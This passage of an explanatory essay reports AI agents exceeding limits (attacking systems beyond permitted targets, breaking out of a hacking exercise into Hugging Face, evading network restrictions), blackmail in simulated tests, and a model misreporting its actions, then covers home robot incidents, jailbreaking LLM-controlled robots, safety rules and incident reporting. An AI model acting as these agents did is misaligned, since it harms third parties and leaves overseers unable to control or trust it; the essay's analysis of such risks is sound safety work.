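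The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't decide which runs the model called real. Something in its reasoning might have produced both that judgment and the blackmail. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its behaviour.

These models are old now, and later tests found a different pattern. In September 2026, Anthropic tested newer models in simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. Mythos 5 usually wrote the same in its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors.

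The two studies used very different tasks. An email assistant has no legitimate reason to blackmail anyone, but a hacking exercise requires an agent to attack something, so whether the target is real matters more in the exercise. It is therefore too early to say that newer models have reversed the habits of older ones.

Even if Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mean what they write, their simulated attacks are still cause for concern, because an agent that attacks only systems it believes are simulated will also attack real ones that it mistakes for simulations. If it attacks 30% of the systems it believes are simulated, and mistakes one real system in ten for a simulation, it will attack 3% of real systems. Mythos 5 kept making this mistake through hundreds of steps. Anthropic suggests that one reason is that much of its models' training takes place in simulations, which may incline them to assume they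 are in one whenever they are unsure.

### After a failed attempt and after a breach

The best-known completed attack of the summer came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026).

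In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

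If developers cared mainly about results, they should have reacted most strongly to Hugging Face. OpenAI's responses don't follow that order:

| Event in 2026 | Known result | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| **July: agents attack Hugging Face** | They entered its systems | A two-week pause in part of its training |
| **July: GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's exercise** | No known harm | A review of how outsiders test its models |
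| **September: an agent gets past network restrictions** | It used a public chatbot | A pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| **September: GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests** | No reported harm | A cancelled release |

The September pause was broader than the one after the Hugging Face incident, although the agent had only reached a chatbot. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported at the end of the month that training was still paused. Such a strong response to a conversation with a chatbot suggests that the company weighed more than outcomes.

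But outcomes may have mattered indirectly. By September, OpenAI had disclosed a series of completed intrusions, including one into Australia's public health insurance system, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Under that pressure, OpenAI might have acted on a warning sign that it would have ignored in June. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done.

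Bad behaviour in tests doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its own documentation described the simulated attacks. The decision may have been reasonable, because OpenAI had evidence that the model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday work.

Someone who cares only about future danger also has good reason to react more strongly to a completed attack, because success is evidence of capacity as well as willingness. The Hugging Face attack in July showed that OpenAI's agents could break into a well-defended company, which a sceptic could have doubted until then. In the terms used for the robot on the stairs, a completed attack raises the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed, so it can justify stronger protective measures without implying that the agents were any more malicious.

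This reasoning doesn't justify ignoring the attack on the maintainer. If the maintainer had approved the code, we would have learned only a little more about the agent's ability, because AISI already considers the margin narrow. Anyone who would have reacted far more strongly to an approval needs another reason, such as the duty to warn people who had installed the software and help them repair the damage.

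Developers can also measure willingness separately from capacity. Anthropic simulated the Hugging Face attack and made the technical steps easy, so that hardly any model would fail for lack of skill. None of the eight production models it tested, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack. A version of an older model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This suggests that training, which the developer controls, can make a model much more willing to attack.

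Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and another version without them. In its tests, the second version behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the extra training had made the first one lazy. Anthropic now says that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

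OpenAI seems to have faced a similar trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks but worse at staying within its limits. OpenAI noticed in time to cancel the release, but Anthropic understood the problem only after Mythos 5 had attacked real systems.

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, Anthropic's blame for its choice depends on what it knew, or should have known, at the time. The evidence was weak then, which counts in Anthropic's favour, but the maintainer's refusal doesn't, because Anthropic had no part in it.

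## Robots in homes: when to release, supervise or withdraw them

The AI agent that tried to get malicious code past a maintainer had no body, but companies are now building AI models into robots and selling some of them for home use. About 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. When one of these robots does something alarming, its owner and maker usually have to decide what to do with it before anyone knows why it happened.

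### The robots

The company 1X designed NEO, a humanoid robot, for homes. 1X charges $20,000 for early delivery, or $499 a month for a subscription that starts later. It planned its first deliveries for 2026, mainly in the United States. According to 1X's *NEO* page, the robot weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms), can lift 154 pounds (70 kilograms), and has a soft body with joints that can't pinch fingers. It works by itself by default. If it doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. The owner can also use a phone and a virtual-reality headset to pilot it from anywhere.

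An American product-liability lawyer, writing on Mondaq, estimates that NEO does 60 to 70% of its work autonomously and that a remote operator does the rest. Whatever the exact share, if a NEO ran into someone on the stairs, investigators would first have to find out whether its software, its owner or a 1X employee was controlling it.

Figure 03, from the American company Figure AI, went into homes for trials in late 2025. The Chinese company Unitree sells the much cheaper R1, and Fauna Robotics launched a small humanoid called Sprout for developers in 2026.

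| Robot | Mass | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **1X NEO** | 30 kg | On order at $20,000 |
| **Figure 03** | About 64 kg | Home trials |
| **Unitree R1** | About 25 kg | On sale from $4,900 |
| **Fauna Sprout** | About 23 kg | Sold to developers |

The masses of the R1 and Sprout are the ones their makers gave at launch. The mass of Figure 03 is estimated from that of its predecessor, which weighs 70 kilograms according to The Robot Report. Figure says the new model is about 9% lighter.

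The weights of the robot on the stairs (25 kilograms) and its planned successor (70 kilograms) are therefore realistic, but speed matters as well as mass. Suppose a NEO walks into the 80-kilogram man at its listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. By the same rough calculation as before, he starts moving at about 0.38 metres per second (1.4 × 30/110). To stop himself without taking a step, he has to press down with his feet about 12 centimetres in front of his centre of gravity. That is about where his toes end, so he might or might not keep his footing.

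NEO's soft body wouldn't do much to protect someone it pushed on the stairs. Padding spreads a push over a longer time, which protects skin and bone, but it doesn't reduce the total push. 1X also lists a head injury criterion below 250, a measure of how hard and for how long a blow accelerates the head. American car-crash tests allow up to 700 for an adult dummy. A robot could do very well on this measure and still knock somebody down the stairs.

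A remote supervisor couldn't do much about a sudden movement either. NEO's hands can move at up to 8 metres per second, so one could cover a metre in an eighth of a second, before anyone could react. Supervision is more useful against slower mistakes, such as carrying a full kettle into a room where a child is playing.

The lawyer says that many of these robots are consumer products and no longer prototypes, whereas Rachman and colleagues still describe humanoids for the home as prototypes. Both descriptions could fit a machine that people can order but that doesn't yet work reliably. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and performs 99% of them as intended still makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a year, it would have to perform about 99.99997% of them as intended. Most of the mistakes would be minor, such as dropping a sock, but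 the robot also works on the landing, where a mistake could make someone fall down the stairs.

### Two kicks

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a blue clown wig was performing martial arts at a park in Urumqi, China, when it spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kilograms, and reports that the boy was not seriously hurt. One viewer commented that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing".

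According to 林's *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, the boy's parent said that the park's manager was controlling the robot. 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) reports that the park later posted a video of the robot with a note on its chest that said "I was wrong!" and blamed its martial-arts master. Unlike the viewer, who blamed the robot seriously, the park was joking. If the parent is right, the manager should explain why the robot was doing flying kicks near children without even a rope between them.

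Another Unitree robot had kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), the museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls. He was still in training. The family asked several times for his qualifications and training records, but nobody produced any.

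As far as anyone has established, the two accidents had much the same cause, a person operating a robot too close to a child. The girl lost her teeth while the boy recovered, a difference that depended mainly on where the foot landed. A barrier would have protected both children, so a park that learned of either accident had the same reason to install one.

The museum's operator settled with the girl's family, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). The robot kicked her during a rehearsal, and the museum formally opened the exhibit a month later. The accident became widely known only in August 2026, almost three months after the kick in Urumqi. In February 2026, between the two kicks, a humanoid at a shopping centre in Chengdu left its planned path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly person, again with no barrier. The shopping centre and the park could both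 have learned from the museum's accident.

### A robot that was hard to switch off

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote-control link reportedly failed. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes several engineers trying to hold it down and struggling to turn it off. Mint's column *All alone with a robot* says they had to pin it down to do so. Nobody has published a full technical explanation, but Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) says the available reports indicate a malfunction, not independent action.

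People standing next to a thrashing robot need a way to stop it, whatever the cause. The Mint column argues for a physical switch that cuts power to the motors and works without Wi-Fi, an app or the robot's cooperation. A voice command is useless if the software that processes it has failed, so this proposal seems right, though incomplete.

A two-legged robot may fall on someone if its power is cut. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* explains that a robot that switches off its motors at the first contact may topple, while one that keeps them on to recover its balance may go on moving dangerously. Engineers distinguish between a stop that cuts power at once and one that cuts it only after bringing the machine to a safe position. The second is usually better on a staircase, provided it doesn't rely on the faulty part.

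Agility Robotics' latest humanoid, which drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, may be a partial answer. A kneeling robot has less far to fall and is easier to switch off safely, so we don't need to suppose that it is afraid, although Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, calls this cowering.

### A push that looked like revenge

The real incident most like the one on the stairs took place in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia. Video shows a customer pushing a humanoid robot, which then moves towards him and makes repeated kicking movements until people intervene. There are no reports of injuries.

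Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) says the video doesn't show that the robot decided to attack, although many viewers thought it was retaliating. Its movements could have come from its programming, from sensors that react to contact or from a remote operator. Kiến Thức adds that a robot trying to regain its balance may swing its arms and step towards whoever is nearby. Newsbeast's *Ρομπότ επιτέθηκε σε άνδρα που το έσπρωξε* says it is unclear whether the episode was real or staged.

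These explanations can be tested in different ways. If the robot was only recovering its balance, it should make the same movements when someone pushes it in an otherwise empty room. If an operator triggered a stored kung-fu routine, the records should contain the command. Until someone checks, "attempted attack" is one of several possible descriptions. Meanwhile, the shop can keep customers away from the robot, as it could with a dog that had lunged at someone.

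Adevărul also describes a robot in China that kicked its developer during a demonstration in September and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. If the remote was the only way to stop the robot, the first kick left him without a way to stop it.

### Tests of the models that control robots

Robots can be tested for dangerous behaviour before they go near a child. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt and colleagues asked several language models which tasks would be acceptable or feasible for a robot. Some of the tasks were harmful, such as taking away a person's wheelchair or cane, or brandishing a kitchen knife to frighten office workers. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

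These models are old now, and newer ones may refuse more often. The tested models also gave only written answers, so none of them attempted any harm. But the results matter to a man whose nephew knows how to instruct his robot, because a safe robot has to refuse some orders from people who are allowed to use it.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used one language model to write instructions that would get past the safeguards of another, and tried this on three robot systems, including a Unitree robot dog. The method often had a success rate of 100%. So a robot that refuses a plain order to push someone may still obey a cleverly worded one.

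The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model recognises danger. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They generated questions from hospital injury reports and pictures of real scenes, then compared the models' answers with what people consider acceptable. The highest agreement was 84.3%, from a model given an automatically generated set of rules to follow. A later version adds videos.

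A robot using the model wouldn't necessarily do something dangerous 16% of the time, because the questions concentrate on hazards and most housework doesn't. A high score would also be only partly reassuring, because recognising a danger can help a robot to cause it as well as avoid it. If the robot on the stairs was planning the man's fall, it had to predict what would make him fall, so it might do well on questions about how people get hurt.

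Public demonstrations are weaker evidence than either kind of test. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that they show what a robot can do in good conditions, but not how it handles rare situations, such as a half-hidden object in a cluttered room. His source is an executive at iMerit, which sells training data and so has an interest in saying that robots need more of it, but the point is sound. A maker testing whether its robot is safe on stairs should send it up hundreds of staircases towards a dummy, changing the lighting, clutter such as laundry, and the direction of approach each time.

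### Which rules wait for an injury

The lawyer on Mondaq says the United States has no coherent set of rules for home robots. Someone injured by a robot can sue over a design defect, a manufacturing defect or a failure to warn. All three claims require an injury, so the man on the stairs, who has been frightened three times but not hurt, probably has no claim.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive works in the same way. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court judging whether a robot is defective has to consider the effects of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale. The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect in a technically complex product. But it compensates people for harm, including damage to property, so it wouldn't provide compensation for three harmless bumps.

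Compensation can reasonably wait for an injury, because until then there is nothing to compensate. Rules meant to prevent injuries shouldn't wait, and some don't. Under section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report a product to the regulator immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The regulator interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, and normally allows up to ten working days to investigate first. The law covers consumer products in general, not robots specifically, so the gap is smaller than the lawyer's complaint suggests.

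The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires a maker with reason to believe that its product is dangerous to correct the problem and tell the authorities. Separately, the maker must report accidents that cause death or serious effects on someone's health. Where a more specific law covers the same risk, as machinery law often will for a robot, that law takes priority.

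| Rule | What triggers it | Would three harmless bumps be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Injury or other damage | No |
| **EU AI Act, reports of serious incidents** | Serious harm, for AI systems classed as high-risk | No |
| **EU product safety, accident reports** | Death or serious effects on health | No |
| **EU product safety, dangerous products** | Reason to believe the product is dangerous | Probably |
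| **US section 15(b)** | Information suggesting a substantial hazard | Probably, once the maker knows the details |

Whether the product is probably dangerous depends on the facts of this case. One bump in a corridor would be weak evidence, but three bumps at the top of a staircase, by different methods, are much stronger evidence, especially when the maker can see that the same push would topple a smaller person.

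Other rules apply before anybody buys the robot. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive in January 2027. Like that directive, it makes the manufacturer assess the risks and requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Under the new regulation, a machine whose behaviour evolves must also stay within its defined task and space. A robot that decided to remove the man from the landing in order to clean it would break that requirement whether or not he fell.

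Technical standards are less settled. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014, before robots like NEO existed. It has also been drafting ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep balancing to stay upright, but that standard is for industrial workplaces rather than homes. In China, a park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that operators of performing robots don't know what they would have to do to comply, because there is no common standard. His own park trains its staff and clears people away before any large movement, but he says such precautions depend entirely on self-discipline.

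### Choosing a response

These rules don't specify what an owner or maker should do with a particular robot. The right response depends on the likely cause, how often and in how many ways the robot has tried to cause harm, what it could do to someone, and who is near it. The table gives a reasonable response to each of the main combinations.

| Likely cause | Attempts | People at risk | Response |
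|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault in one robot** | One, or several alike | Nobody it could injure | Repair it and test the repair |
| **Fault in one robot** | One, or several alike | Someone frail, or anyone near stairs | Keep it away from them until the repair passes a test |
| **Misread task** | Several, by different methods | Anyone near the task | Correct the task, limit speed and force, and supervise the robot's return |
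| **A person's order** | Any number | The target and anyone nearby | Cut off that person's access and make the software refuse such orders |
| **Plan that requires harm, or cause unknown** | Several, by different methods | Anyone it could injure | Withdraw the robot and keep its records |
| **Shared software** | A second robot does the same | Other households | Halt the fleet, or at least the dangerous function |
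| **Cause not yet corrected** | Any number | Anyone a stronger model could injure | Refuse to release the stronger model |

Nobody will know the cause at first, so the owner should act on the worst explanation that is reasonably likely and could lead to a serious injury. The worst explanation doesn't matter much if the robot weighs 300 grams, but if it is holding a kettle, even a fairly unlikely explanation could justify switching it off for the afternoon.

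The responses also differ in who can carry them out. An owner can put a gate on the landing or stop using the robot. Only the maker can correct every copy of the software, and it needs owners' reports to know a correction is needed. Refusing release is also mostly up to the maker, because American law doesn't generally require a regulator to approve a consumer robot before it goes on sale. Companies sometimes refuse, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

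A restriction on a robot should come with a test for lifting it. If a robot is kept off the stairs and its maker can't say what it would have to do to be allowed back, the owner will probably get tired of waiting and open the gate himself.

### The robot on the stairs and its successor

After the first evening, a sensor fault is the best explanation, but the bump happened at the top of a staircase, so the second row of the table applies. The man should keep the robot off the landing and have its sensors checked. Doing this is little trouble, and it would have prevented the incident on the second evening.

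After the second evening, he should no longer assume that the robot has a simple fault. It stood still until his hands were full. It may have misread its task, for example by trying to take the laundry basket from him, but it may also have been trying to hurt him. If he keeps using the robot downstairs, it should move slowly, carry nothing hot or sharp, and work only when someone is watching. He should also tell the maker what happened.

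After the third evening, he should switch the robot off and keep its records. It has tried different methods, nobody knows why, and his mother visits. He doesn't have to believe that it wants to hurt him, because even if it only wants the basket, it has shown that it will keep finding new ways to reach him on the landing.

The maker's next step depends on the technician's tests. If they indicate that the robot misread its task, the maker can correct the error and return the robot under supervision. If they indicate that the robot's plan required a fall, and a second robot with the same software behaves the same way, the maker has to act in every house where that software is in use.

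If all the robots in a fleet misread the same task, it may be enough to stop them taking things from people near stairs until an update is ready. But a plan that requires someone to get hurt calls for switching off every robot, because one that is only restricted near stairs could pursue the same plan in the kitchen.

The maker should not release the 70-kilogram successor until it has found and corrected the cause of the three bumps. It should test the correction first in the present robot, where a failure does little damage, and then in the heavier one, with a dummy in place of a person.

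The maker may prefer to release the successor on time and limit its speed. By the same rough calculation, a 70-kilogram robot moving at about half a metre per second would set the man moving no faster than the 25-kilogram robot does at one metre per second. A slower robot would be much safer in a simple collision, and a speed limit may be enough if the cause was a sensor fault. But it is a poor substitute for finding the cause. The calculation ignores motors that keep pushing, and a slow robot can still fall on somebody or leave a basket in a dark doorway. The limit would also have to be in hardware, or in separate software that the robot's AI can't change.

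### False alarms and lost help

If a maker withdrew a robot after every bump, it would soon have few left in use. Suppose 20,000 robots each harmlessly bump into someone near a staircase about once a year, at random. In any month, about 1,600 of them will do so at least once, but only about two will do so at least three times. Withdrawing a robot after three such bumps in a month would therefore catch the robot on the stairs without causing many false alarms. A single bump could lead to a milder response, such as an automatic check of the sensors.

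A robot with a loose camera will have far more than its share of real bumps, so they aren't spread at random. This doesn't count against the rule, because that robot shouldn't be on the stairs either.

A false alarm harms some people more than others. If the man on the stairs loses his robot for a week, he has to carry his own laundry. But if a woman who can't bend down relies on a robot to pick up her medicine when she drops it, taking the robot away for a week could put her in more danger than leaving it with her. Hundt and colleagues were right to count removing someone's cane as a harm, and a company that remotely disables the robot that fetches the cane does something similar.

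Before the maker withdraws a robot that a woman depends on, she should get a replacement, such as a carer or a robot running an older version of the software. If neither is available, the maker could allow the tasks she needs most, at low speed and with supervision. Her view should count for a lot, because she knows how much she depends on the robot and would be taking most of the risk. It should count for less when other people are at risk. She can reasonably accept a small chance that the robot will knock her over, but not on behalf of a grandson too young to understand the risk.

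Her case doesn't justify releasing a model that nobody has tested properly, because someone who depends on a robot and couldn't get up after a fall needs a reliable one more than anyone else.

### Supervision and privacy

A remote supervisor has to see what the robot sees. The lawyer on Mondaq lists what a humanoid could collect at home, including video of every room it enters, recordings of people's voices, a complete floor plan and the way each person walks. Guests may be recorded without having agreed to it. So a family that accepts supervision because the robot has behaved oddly could end up with a stranger watching them at home.

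Some of this intrusion on privacy is avoidable. The supervisor may need to see the landing when the robot is near someone on it, but hardly ever needs to see the bedroom. The owner should be able to tell when someone is watching and to refuse to be watched, although the maker may then reasonably bar that robot from using the stairs.

The lawyer points out that anyone investigating an injury will need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of its AI model. Investigating a near miss requires the same evidence, because without it the technician can't distinguish a lost camera image from a planned push. The robot could keep its detailed recordings in the house and overwrite them after a few days, unless the owner reports an incident. The EU's Machinery Regulation is narrower. It requires machines whose behaviour evolves to record data about safety-related decisions and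 keep it for a year, which needn't mean keeping a year of video.

### Making near misses worth reporting

A company that records every near miss creates evidence that can be used against it in a lawsuit. Its insurer may ask awkward questions, and newspapers may call the robot a killer. If the company records nothing and no one gets hurt, it will probably avoid all this. A remote operator who made a mistake also has a reason not to report it.

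Aviation had a similar problem. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching an airport near Washington when its crew misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, the crew of a United Airlines flight had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for warning other airlines.

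In 1976, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA. Pilots, controllers and others report to NASA, which isn't responsible for punishing anyone and removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA doesn't use the reports to penalise the people who sent them. If it learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty if the person reported the violation within ten days, it was inadvertent and their recent record is clean. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

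A system like this would suit home robots well. Technicians, remote operators and owners could report incidents to a body that doesn't impose penalties. That body would look for patterns across makers and publish what it found. Some experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 have called for incident reporting for robots in public places. If the museum in Xiangyang had reported its accident to such a body in November 2025, the park in Urumqi could have read about it before Children's Day.

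A pilot who reports a mistake is often on the aeroplane, and so has a reason to be careful even without the threat of punishment. A robot company is not in physical danger from its robots, so promising not to punish it might only make it careless. Protection from punishment should therefore cover the individuals who make reports, while the company keeps its ordinary duty to correct hazards it knows about. Regulators should also avoid treating a company with many reports as more dangerous than one with few, because the company with few may not be looking for hazards.

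Reporting without blame also fits what we can know at the time. On the first evening, the man can say that the robot ran into him at the top of the stairs, but not whether it was trying to. If he had to say on the form who was at fault, he might not send it. The form should cover what the robot did, where he was standing and what he was holding. If the records later show that his nephew gave the order, the nephew shouldn't escape blame just because he filed a report first.
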